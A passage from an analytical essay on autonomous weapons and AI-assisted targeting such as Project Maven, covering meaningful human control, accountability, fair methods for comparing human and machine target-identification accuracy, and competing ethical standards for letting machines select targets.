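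But people choose the place a Tomahawk flies to, just as they choose a bomber pilot's coordinates, while at Bakhmut they had chosen only an area. Launching the drones satisfied part of Article 36's original account of meaningful human control, because it was a positive act by a person, and launch records could make that person accountable. But Article 36 also wanted operators to know why any specific object had been suggested as a target, and without a link nobody can. The commander in the valley can reasonably reply that every object the weapon could attack there is a radar, whereas the owner of the quadcopters had no comparable answer for a wounded soldier.

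Campaigners doubt that even the accountability would be real. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz explains how accountability could fail in court. Once jamming cuts off a drone, only what people did before launch matters for liability, but international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

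The opposing view is that whoever deploys a weapon is already responsible for what it does. This view is strongest when the harm was foreseeable, since a commander who releases a weapon that seeks out human targets over an inhabited village can hardly claim the harm was unexpected. It is weaker when the planning was careful and the software failed in a way that nobody had seen in testing. In that case, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposal would at least give the victims someone to bring a claim against.

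In a working paper for the group, the ICRC (2026) supports a ban on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It ties the ban to requirements that the weapons be predictable and their operation traceable. Limits set before launch are essential to this approach, but the ICRC's proposed treaty also requires supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. Read strictly, those requirements would exclude a weapon with no communications link even in the empty valley, which seems hard to justify if the limits do keep everyone else out.

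Review after a strike can't make up for limits that were too loose, because nobody can control an attack that has already happened. It can improve the limits on the next attack, and commanders who expect an investigation may set them more carefully. But both benefits depend on investigators reaching the site. They are least likely to reach it behind enemy lines, where jamming and distance give an army the most reason to use weapons without a communications link.

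## How to compare human and machine accuracy fairly

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank in military imagery 84 per cent of the time. Project Maven's software was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, according to a summary by the Kyiv Independent (2024). Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, gives the same 84 and 60 per cent but for "objects" in general. It adds that the people were analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, and that the software's training pictures over-represented desert scenes.

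The figures are more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of what Maven can do now, but newer ones are scarce. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The Afghanistan figure is probably older than Bloomberg's, because US forces left the country in 2021. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that automatic target recognition on drones has not succeeded, though the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Nobody appears to have published a newer test comparing soldiers with Maven.

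The two summaries also leave out most of what a reader would need to interpret the old result.

| What a reader would need to know | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Did both see the same pictures? | One side may have had sharper or easier ones |
| How long did each have? | Soldiers with ten seconds may do much worse than soldiers with ten minutes |
| How many pictures were there? | With 25, the scores would be 21 and 15 correct, and the gap might be luck |
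| What counted as one success? | A program that marks a tank in 60 of 100 video frames scores 60 per cent by frame and 100 per cent by tank |
| How many false alarms did each raise? | A program that marks every vehicle finds every tank |
| How did the soldiers do in snow? | They may have got worse too |
| Who decided which objects were tanks? | If the answer key is wrong, so are both scores |

False alarms may explain why two accounts of Maven's early days seem to contradict each other. *Trajectory* cites an accuracy of about 80 per cent on people, vehicles and buildings in the Middle East, but does not describe the test. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. These could both be true of the same software. If a program finds 80 of the 100 people in view and also marks 100 bushes as people, it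 has found 80 per cent of the people, but about 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

Measured accuracy depends on the unit counted. Maven's first algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so their marks flickered on and off, as Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Scoring that software by frame would have given a very different result from scoring it by person.

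### When people's labels count as the truth

Testers can't score a soldier or a program until someone decides what each picture shows. The answer they treat as correct is called the reference standard. Often it is a label that a person gave to the same picture, so the score measures how often the machine agrees with that person.

Suppose the only possible answers are "fighter" and "not a fighter". The labels are right 85 per cent of the time, the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and the machine's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. The machine agrees with a label when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

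0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 81.5 per cent

The test counts every disagreement against the machine, including the many in which the machine was right and the label was wrong. A second machine that copied all the labellers' mistakes would score 100 per cent while being right only 85 per cent of the time, so testers who chose by score would pick the less accurate machine.

If testers know how accurate the labels are, they can sometimes correct the score. Let *r* be the accuracy of the labels and *a* the rate of agreement. The machine's true accuracy is then

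(*a* + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1)

For the first machine this gives 0.665 / 0.7 = 95 per cent, which is correct. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* points out that corrections of this kind need independent errors. For the machine that copies the labellers, the formula gives 121 per cent, so the testers can at least see that something is wrong. Partial copying is more dangerous because the result can look plausible. Suppose a machine is wrong on 15 clips in 100 and shares seven of those mistakes with the labellers. It agrees with 84 of the labels, and the formula puts its accuracy at almost 99 per cent when the true figure is 85.

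The geographer Giles Foody simulated many such cases in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023). He found that independent errors in the labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly shared errors make it look better. With enough shared errors, even a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high score.

Small labelling errors distort test results most when targets are rare. Suppose a test contains 1,000 people, ten of them fighters, and the labellers are right 98 per cent of the time about both fighters and non-fighters. They correctly label about ten fighters and wrongly label about 20 other people as fighters. A perfect machine would flag only the ten real fighters. Because the labels show about 30 fighters, the testers would conclude that the machine had missed two thirds of them.

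Dentistry offers some evidence of how much the choice of reference standard can distort measured accuracy. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard either was a person's reading of the same image or could not be determined. One commercial product found 92.3 per cent of the diseased teeth when the standard was two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, where the standard was specialists' reading of separate three-dimensional scans, the product found 47.9 per cent and clinicians found 65.3 per cent. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the choice of standard may account for only part of the gap between the product's two results.

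If an X-ray doesn't show a lesion, the software and the dentist who labels the X-ray both miss it, and the test counts the software's answer as correct. The same thing happens with drone video. If a child is behind a wall, the labeller writes "no children", the program also detects none, and the test counts that as correct. Hiding the program's output from the labeller would not help, because both work from the same picture.

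A label made from the video is still a reasonable standard for things the video can show, such as whether a figure is carrying something long. But a score against such labels is misleading when an army reports it as accuracy at finding fighters.

Treating supervisors' approvals as the correct answers would be worse. The hypothetical deferential supervisor approved about 167 of 189 flags. An army that used those approvals as its standard would conclude that the machine was right 88 per cent of the time, when only 48 per cent of the people it flagged were lawful targets.

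Human labels can also favour one side when people and machines are compared. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* compared two tests against an imperfect standard. The estimated difference between the tests was badly wrong mainly when one test strongly shared the standard's errors and the other did not. If colleagues of the 18th Airborne Corps analysts labelled the pictures in the Maven test, the analysts may have had this advantage. A program trained on the same colleagues' labels would have had it too.

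### Where better answers come from

In a staged trial, the organisers know who and what is in the scene because they arranged it. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes heat-camera footage that researchers scored against the number of people on the ground. Neither the algorithm nor a human viewer could find some of those people, because plants covered them or they were no warmer than the rocks around them. Labels made from the footage would have left these people out, so the misses would not have been counted. The algorithm also marked hot rocks and reflective branches as people, though a viewer could tell the difference by eye.

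In a 2020 military exercise at Fort Liberty, a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system passed it to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Such an exercise can show whether the software recognises a tank, but it shows little about false alarms unless the organisers also include many objects that look like tanks from above.

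Staged trials work well for identifying individuals, since the organisers know each volunteer's name. They also work for visible facts such as whether someone holds a rifle. They work much less well for the category "fighter", because the organisers would have to assign that role to some volunteers, and the test would then measure how well people and programs recognise volunteers acting as fighters.

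Investigators on the ground can collect evidence that cameras miss, such as a dead man's employment records or his neighbours' accounts. But they usually go to places that have been bombed, so they can count people the army attacked wrongly and have little chance of counting fighters it failed to notice. A comparison based only on their findings would favour whichever method, human or machine, led to fewer attacks.

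It may also remain unclear who the victims were. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review. The detection was a success if the task was to find vehicles, but a false match if the task was to find enemies and Barakat is telling the truth. No neutral body has ruled on his claim.

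Another way to improve the standard is to use several labellers. If three people are each right 85 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 94 per cent of the time:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

Using several labellers, like adding a second supervisor, doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends collecting several expert readings of the same data, so that testers can at least measure how unreliable the readings are. Even experts often disagree, and Foody cites rates of up to about 30 per cent in work with satellite and aerial imagery. But close agreement doesn't prove the labels right, so ideally each labeller should have different evidence, such as the video, intercepted calls or a visit to the village.

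If testers leave out the cases that are still disputed after all this, both humans and machines will look more accurate, because disputed cases tend to be the hard ones. Testers could report a range instead. Suppose an army attacks 100 people, and investigators establish that 60 were fighters and 25 were civilians but cannot settle the other 15. Then between 60 and 75 per cent of the people attacked were fighters. If a machine's range is 60 to 75 per cent and a crew's is 65 to 80 per cent, testers cannot tell from that evidence which is more accurate, because the ranges overlap.

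### The same task for people and machines

Whether people or machines score higher can depend on the time and instructions that testers give people. The clearest evidence comes from *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 153 people and 20 AI models questions about 960 ordinary pictures. In the main experiment, each question had two possible answers. Some people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then learned the question, while others read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

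People were right 66.9 per cent of the time after a glimpse of a picture, and 81.0 per cent when they knew the question and could take their time. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. The models and pictures were the same in both comparisons, so seven of the models could be reported as better or worse than humans, depending on which human score was used.

Many published comparisons leave out such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on tests of this type. About half gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim of better-than-human performance that was based on one person. They recommend giving both sides the same trials, reporting how experienced the people were and how much they differed, and checking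 that screens don't put anyone at a disadvantage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that both sides should have the same instructions, form of answer and tools.

A person and a program given the same footage may not get the same detail, because the program can examine every part of a large picture at full resolution while the person sees it shrunk to fit a screen. On one set of questions about small details, Kang's participants were right only 60.6 per cent of the time even under the best conditions, though an earlier report had put human accuracy at almost 99 per cent. Kang and colleagues think some details may have been too small on a screen of fixed size, and advise testers to allow zooming or to describe the human score as limited by the display. An army testing the supervisors of a weapon should use their real screen if it wants to know how well they will do, and let them zoom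 if it wants to know whether people could do better with a different screen.

A fair comparison must also report false attacks and missed targets separately. Suppose viewers and a program each judge 1,000 clips, 100 of which show lawful targets.

| | Viewers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets missed, out of 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Other people wrongly approved, out of 900 | 10 | 45 |
| Correct answers, out of 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

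Both are "95 per cent accurate", but the program would have caused 45 wrong attacks and the viewers ten. To compare them fairly, testers could raise the program's threshold until it also wrongly approves only ten people, then count the targets it misses. If it misses fewer than the viewers' 40, it is better than they are on this test, however much or little missed targets matter.

The test should also cover the conditions in which the army will fight, with a separate score for each. A program that is right 70 per cent of the time against dry ground and 30 per cent against jungle scores 62 per cent overall if four fifths of the test pictures show dry ground, but 38 per cent if only one fifth do. Maven also struggled with tanks whose turrets had blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*. People should be tested on the same snow, jungle and wreckage, since a machine's 30 per cent in snow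 is hard to judge without knowing how soldiers would have done. Cowley and colleagues note that people, unlike algorithms, get tired. Supervisors work long shifts, so the test should show people some of the clips in their eighth hour, even though researchers in many experiments try to remove the effects of fatigue.

The choice of cases can also determine the result. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team asserted that the ten victims of the 2021 Kabul strike, in which Maven played no part, would have lived if the project had put AI on drone feeds sooner. Kraus also reports that another member, who had witnessed an attack on friendly forces in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Pentagon could test such claims by running current software on its old footage. But if every clip came from an attack that people got wrong, the people would score zero and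 almost any program would beat them. The clips would have to include attacks that people got right and occasions when they rightly held fire, in realistic proportions.

### Testing people with the machine

An army that plans to use a machine and a supervisor together needs to test them together. It can't work out their joint performance from separate scores, because seeing the machine's answer changes the answers people give.

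*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tested people as they searched pictures for armed figures, with and without help from a detection program. It tracked their eyes and divided missed targets into search errors, where the viewer never looked at the target, and recognition errors, where the viewer looked at an enemy but judged them a friend. With the program's help, viewers who were already good at telling targets from other people made no fewer recognition errors. Weaker viewers may have made slightly fewer, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

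A well-known success of Maven's illustrates this distinction. During a live raid in Somalia, an early algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Correcting that search error is valuable to soldiers walking towards the bushes, but it doesn't show that the algorithm could distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

A test of how well a supervisor works with a program also measures the effect of the program's display. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's users had to decide whether to mark a detected person with a box or a blob, because a blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. A supervisor might therefore do worse with an accurate program than without one if the program's mark hides the evidence.

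A complete experiment would compare four arrangements on the same kinds of clips: a person alone, the program alone, a person who sees the program's answer, and two people who judge separately. The last should be included because an army could spend the money on a second supervisor. Testers should vary the order of the arrangements, so that people don't do better on the last one just because they have had more practice, and no one should judge the same clip twice.

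### A lone viewer or a whole crew

Most experiments show one person a video clip or still image, because that is cheap and easy to control. Soldiers can reasonably object that they usually have other ways to identify a target. If a crew sees a man with a rifle in a field, it can radio a patrol to ask what he is doing, consult someone who knows that farmers there carry rifles, or keep watching to see whether he starts farming. An experiment that removes these options may measure eyesight more than military judgement.

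The objection is reasonable, but crew members can also talk each other into mistakes, as they did in Uruzgan and Kabul. An army should therefore test both the crew and the lone viewer rather than assume that the crew would score higher.

Which result matters more depends on whom the machine would replace. If a supervisor would approve nominations from short clips, the right comparison is the lone viewer, and citing the record of full crews as evidence that the check works would be misleading. If an autonomous weapon would go where a crew would otherwise have gone, it should be compared with a full crew that has its radio. The weapon should then be tested with whatever information it would have in the field. Its software may also combine several sources. The Maven Smart System, for example, has about 179 data feeds, according to Manson.

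Letting a crew wait can make it look more accurate than a program that must always answer. Suppose a crew decides on 70 clips out of 100, gets 67 right, and asks for more time on the other 30. Its accuracy on the cases it decided is 96 per cent. A program that has to answer all 100 and gets 85 right looks worse, but perhaps only because it had to answer the hard ones. Testers should let the program withhold its 30 least certain answers and compare again. They should also record the effects of waiting, since some of the people in the crew's 30 undecided clips would have left before it decided, and a few might have attacked.

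### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Two systems with the same score can fail in very different ways. Suppose that in a test, many supervisors, taken together, wrongly flag five of every 100 harmless people, roughly at random. A program also wrongly flags five in every 100, because it flags every shepherd carrying a crook and they make up 5 per cent of the harmless people. If the army then fights in a valley where 40 per cent of harmless people are shepherds with crooks, the supervisors will still wrongly flag about five in every 100, but the program will flag 40.

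Adding people can reduce scattered errors. If three supervisors judge separately and the majority decides, a 5 per cent error rate falls to about 0.7 per cent, as long as their mistakes are independent. A program run three times on the same clip would normally repeat its mistake. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If even a small share of them rely on detections from one model, a fault in it could affect many units on the same day. An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it repeatedly, for example by dressing fighters in whatever the program ignores.

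Repeated errors are easier to correct. Once developers find the fault with the shepherds, they can fix it in every copy of the program, whereas no order will stop thousands of supervisors from making occasional slips. But an update can also introduce a new fault into every copy, so the army would have to repeat the test after each update.

The contrast between people and programs is less sharp in practice. People who are given the same briefing or bad picture often make the same mistakes. In Kang's experiment, the mistakes that people made and the best models avoided were concentrated in questions that often depended on small details. But different models tended to fail on different questions. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they had time, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. A second model from another developer might therefore catch some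 of the first's errors. The pictures were not drone footage, though, and two military models trained on the same desert videos could easily both fail on jungle footage.

Testers have to look for repeated errors, because an average score doesn't reveal them. They can report mistakes separately for each place, type of clothing and object carried. They can also film one scene several times with a single change, such as having the same man carry a rifle, then a crook, then a crutch. Adding similar clips to the test would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't expose an error in identifying shepherds if none of the clips showed one.

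## How accurate a machine must be before it may identify people alone

A fair test can show how often a machine and a human crew would attack the wrong person. People who accept the same test results still disagree about how accurate the machine must be to work without a supervisor. Some would accept a machine that matches people, while others would require one that does better. Some would require one that does far better, because its mistakes can repeat across thousands of attacks. Others would never let a machine identify people alone, however accurate it was.

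### Certifying the machine instead of supervising it

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics who once flew fighters for the US Navy, argued for certification in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People identify targets badly when they are short of time and information.
2. A supervisor who has to approve or stop an attack is usually short of both, so the supervisor's control is largely an illusion.
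3. An army can test a weapon thoroughly before using it.
4. An army should use whichever method makes fewer mistakes.

So if a weapon proves better than people, the army should certify it and let it work alone. Cummings thinks the army would even be obliged to use it.

Her main evidence for the first premise is an accident on 14 April 1994. Two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

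Cummings would still have people decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. A better weapon can't correct a mistake in that decision. The American bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 went where planners had sent them, but the planners had meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away. For fixed, well-mapped targets, she thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already does better than a pilot. For moving or unexpected targets, she wants proof that a weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", and in 2019 she thought no weapon could be shown to meet that standard.

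One objection is that the tests may not resemble the next battlefield. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) gives some of the best evidence for this. Half of the self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 probably happened because a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had anticipated neither problem, so about five in six crashes were of a kind that emerged only on real roads, where nobody was trying to fool the cars.

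Suppose a weapon completes 149 test engagements without attacking anyone wrongly. A weapon that attacked someone wrongly in 2 per cent of engagements would have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that result (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05), so the test is fairly good evidence that the true error rate is below 2 per cent. But this holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy can change the conditions on purpose.

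Supporters of certification can reply that enemies deceive people too, and that armies send platoons to places where they haven't been tested. They can also make certificates narrower. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a philosophical article, argues that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio signal may work perfectly and still hit a civilian transmitter if someone fires it near one. The article recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. A certificate based on this approach would name a task, a place and a trained crew, and would lapse if any of them changed.

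This answers much of the objection, but it does not cover the period after an enemy changes tactics and before the army finds out. The comparison with cars is also a stronger argument for testing than for removing the supervisor. According to Cummings, every self-driving car company still relied on remote operators to help cars in difficulty, and a weapon working alone would have no such help.

Cummings also makes an exception to her own rule for generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) calls for a moratorium on weapons controlled by it until engineers can predict when it will make things up. Much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the failure rates she cites are weak evidence about current models. Her condition is still interesting because even a model that seldom made mistakes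 would fail it if nobody could predict when it would make them.

### When matching people is enough

The case for a human benchmark starts from the fact that armies can lawfully send people to fight who will misidentify some of their targets. Whether the law requires a person to make the identification is disputed, but if it does not, a weapon that misidentifies targets no more often than people do should be lawful too. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, suggest that the debate over autonomous weapons tends to play down human limitations. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, responded to an early call for a ban from Human Rights Watch by proposing that some autonomous weapons, if states developed and regulated them properly, might endanger civilians less than other weapons do.

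*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state must deploy an autonomous weapon that matches the average performance of systems with a human in the loop. Since accuracy would be equal, the article bases this duty on the welfare of soldiers, fewer of whom would suffer psychological harm or carry the guilt of killing wrongly.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) recounts a dispute over whether robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that they could, because a robot feels no fear, anger or urge to save itself. Noel Sharkey replied that foreseeable technology did not support this hope, and that autonomous weapons meeting each other in battle would behave unpredictably.

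If crews often can't tell whom they are watching, as in Uruzgan and Kabul, their low score may also be a reason for armies to attack fewer people whom they can identify only from the air. A machine that matched those crews would continue a bad practice and make it easier.

Defenders of the benchmark can answer that holding fire may also get people killed, since the armed figure by the road may really be waiting to attack the convoy. They can also say that if the army is going to attack anyway, turning down an equally accurate machine protects nobody. The second reply is sound, but it applies only to attacks that would happen without the machine, so it doesn't help justify attacks that the machine makes possible.

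Requiring a machine only to match the average crew is also a problem, because an army with unusually careful crews would lower its standards by adopting such a machine.

### What a reasonable commander could have believed

Courts generally ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision, rather than applying an error rate. The best-known example is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, which they did not. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other charges but acquitted him of this one, because the danger as it appeared to him could have justified an honest belief that the destruction was necessary.

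This standard works fairly well for the person who launches an autonomous weapon. A court can ask what the commander knew about the weapon's test results, the area and the people likely to be there, and whether launching it was reasonable given that knowledge. The commander would know in advance that some attacks would be mistaken, but a general who sends out fifty human crews knows this too.

The test of reasonable belief transfers badly to a weapon's own identifications, because a weapon has no beliefs. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have attacked, but it is unclear what information counts as available to a machine. A busy crew may have a good excuse for missing a child who appears in the corner of a few video frames. Software processes the whole of every frame, so if everything its camera records counts as available, the test is much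 stricter for the machine than for the crew.

Judging by reasonableness also means excusing understandable mistakes and condemning absurd ones. Cummings's 2019 article shows image-recognition software misidentifying a school bus in unusual positions, such as on its side, a mistake few people would make. Suppose a machine makes one absurd mistake in every 100 attacks, and a crew makes five that anybody might have made. A court could condemn the machine's mistake and excuse the crew's five, although the crew wrongly killed more people. So although reasonableness is a sensible test for deciding whom to blame, it is a poor one for choosing between two ways of identifying targets.

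*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) offers a better tool for that choice, called a tolerance level. When a government decides how strong a bridge must be, for example, it weighs the cost to build it against its value, the expected harm from a collapse and who would suffer that harm. If the bridge then fails in conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overloaded lorry is responsible. If it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame.

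For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet the standard. Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. Regulators couldn't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug met that rule, so they would have to count cases across everyone who took it. Similarly, one wrongful attack would not show that a weapon had exceeded its tolerance level. An army would have to count wrongful attacks to know whether it had.

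### Asking for more than human accuracy

Simpson and Müller hold that a killer robot is permissible only if it distributes risk fairly, and they think some will. This approach does not require the tolerated error rate to match the human one. A weapon that spares soldiers but moves the danger onto civilians, who gain nothing from it and never agreed to it, may need to be considerably safer than the soldiers it replaces.

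The number of attacks supplies a more exact reason for strictness. Let *h* be the share of a human team's attacks that are wrongful, *m* the machine's share, and *k* the number of people the machine engages for each one the team would engage. The machine causes no more wrongful attacks in total than the team if

*m* ≤ *h* / *k*

If *h* is 5 per cent and the machine engages twice as many people as the team would, it must get its rate down to 2.5 per cent. If it engages no more people than the team would, it only has to match the team's rate, so the stricter standard is the same as the human benchmark.

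A machine with a lower average error rate than a human crew can still put some people at greater risk if its mistakes are concentrated, like those of the program that flagged every shepherd with a crook. Suppose the machine makes the same number of attacks in each of ten districts and its average error rate is 2 per cent, but every mistake falls in one district. The rate there is 20 per cent, so people in that district would be much safer with a crew that was wrong 5 per cent of the time everywhere. A standard that the weapon has to meet separately in each district would catch this.

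However, a strict standard can lead to more wrongful attacks. An army might have crews that are wrong 5 per cent of the time and a machine that is wrong 4 per cent of the time, but keep using the crews until a machine gets below 0.5 per cent. If it would attack 1,000 people during the wait either way, using the crews would result in ten more wrongful attacks than using the current machine.

Those who want a wide margin can reply that tests tend to overstate the accuracy of a machine the army wants to buy, and that an error rate measured at 4 per cent might be 8 per cent in the field. That seems a good reason for some margin, but not obviously for a tenfold one. If the concern is the number of attacks, the army could limit that number directly and accept a less accurate machine.

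### Refusing at any accuracy

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic argument from responsibility against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines such a weapon bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers are not responsible, he argues, because they built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict. Its commander is not responsible either, because the commander could not control its actions. Nor can anyone meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use these weapons, because war requires somebody to answer for each killing.

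Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but that does not excuse Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader who armed children. Whoever gives a weapon to an agent that lacks the competence to use it is responsible for the likely results. This reply is strong when the harm was likely, but the objection still has some force when it was not. The objection also still influences legislators. The summary of a US bill, the *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), puts human accountability at the centre of its provision on lethal weapons without human involvement.

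Other objections concern the victim's dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a machine reduces its target to an object and leaves the person no human being to appeal to. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who think no autonomous weapon can be lawful, apply the administrative-law idea that people who hold power over others must exercise discretion themselves.

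Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, think such arguments don't fully explain why a soldier's decision to fire differs morally from a programmer's. They offer a new version, granting for the sake of argument that machines may obey the law better than people. Its main premise is that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but he didn't feel like it. An autonomous weapon would have fired, and an army of them might constantly attack everyone the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a person must be able to refuse each attack, because the freedom not to kill is part of the dignity of both the soldier and the target.

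But as Heller (2023) points out, anyone who counts soldiers' mercy must also count the soldiers who kill civilians on purpose. The argument may also condemn artillery, which few people think violates human dignity, because gunners who shell a trench from twenty kilometres away can't see the people they might spare. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a gunner can refuse to fire, but an officer can also refuse to launch an autonomous weapon.

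A supervisor also has to do little to satisfy this argument. Shany and Shereshevsky accept decision-support systems, even when users defer to them heavily, because users keep the formal power to say no. A supervisor who presses "yes" several hundred times a day would meet their requirement while stopping hardly any false matches. Their argument is a reason to keep a person involved, but that person may not protect a farmer whom the machine has mistaken for a fighter.

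The hardest objection for anyone who rejects delegation is that, if a machine would wrongly kill fewer people, refusing to use it would lead to the deaths of civilians who had no say in the decision. Part of the benefit would be a chance of mercy for enemy fighters. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines which dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering could override their argument, though they don't say how large the improvement would have to be. They also concede that their argument would be weaker against a weapon programmed to show restraint, such as one forbidden to attack anyone who is unarmed and half dressed.

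People who reject delegation however accurate the machine need a different answer. The most promising one is that the army can also choose not to attack, so if it sends a human crew that kills a farmer, the blame lies with the army and not with those who opposed the machine. This is persuasive when the attack is optional, but much less so when the target is about to fire rockets at a town and somebody has to stop it.

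### Twenty wrongful attacks against five

Suppose a human team attacks 100 people in a month, and five of them are not lawful targets. A machine makes this mistake with only 2 in every 100 people, but it attacks 1,000 people in the same month. It therefore attacks 980 lawful targets, compared with the team's 95, and 20 people who are not lawful targets, compared with the team's five.

The machine easily meets the human benchmark, and according to the argument in the APA's blog, the army would have a duty to use it. It probably also passes Cummings's test for the weapon, if 2 per cent counts as significantly better than 5. But Cummings leaves the choice of targets to people, and warns that capable weapons might make governments less inclined to seek diplomatic solutions. Whether to attack ten times as many people is a choice about targets, and certifying the weapon's accuracy does not settle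 it.

The machine fails the standard that takes account of scale, which would require an error rate of 0.5 per cent. Shany and Shereshevsky would object to the 980 lawful attacks as well as the 20 wrongful ones, since nobody had a chance to spare any of those people. Their exception for machines that greatly reduce suffering would be hard to invoke when wrongful attacks had quadrupled.

Which of these verdicts is most convincing depends largely on what the army would do without the machine.

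| Attacks without the machine | Attacks with the machine | Wrongful attacks without it | Wrongful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, because the army limits it | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000, by using more teams or taking longer | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 |

In the first two rows, refusing to use the machine means 3 or 30 more wrongful attacks, and an objection based on dignity has to be very strong to outweigh that. In the last row, using the machine adds 15 wrongful attacks and 885 lawful ones. The lawful attacks might shorten the war or prevent attacks on civilians, as a commander could argue, but that is a claim about strategy, and the machine's accuracy is not evidence for it.

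An army could benefit from the machine's accuracy without increasing wrongful attacks by limiting the machine to 250 engagements a month. At a 2 per cent error rate, it would make five wrongful attacks, the same number as the team, and reach 245 lawful targets. Without a limit, the error rate may rise above 2 per cent, because an army usually begins with its clearest targets and the later ones are likely to be more doubtful. If the machine were wrong about 2 per cent of the first 100 people and 6 per cent of the next 900, it would wrongly attack 56.

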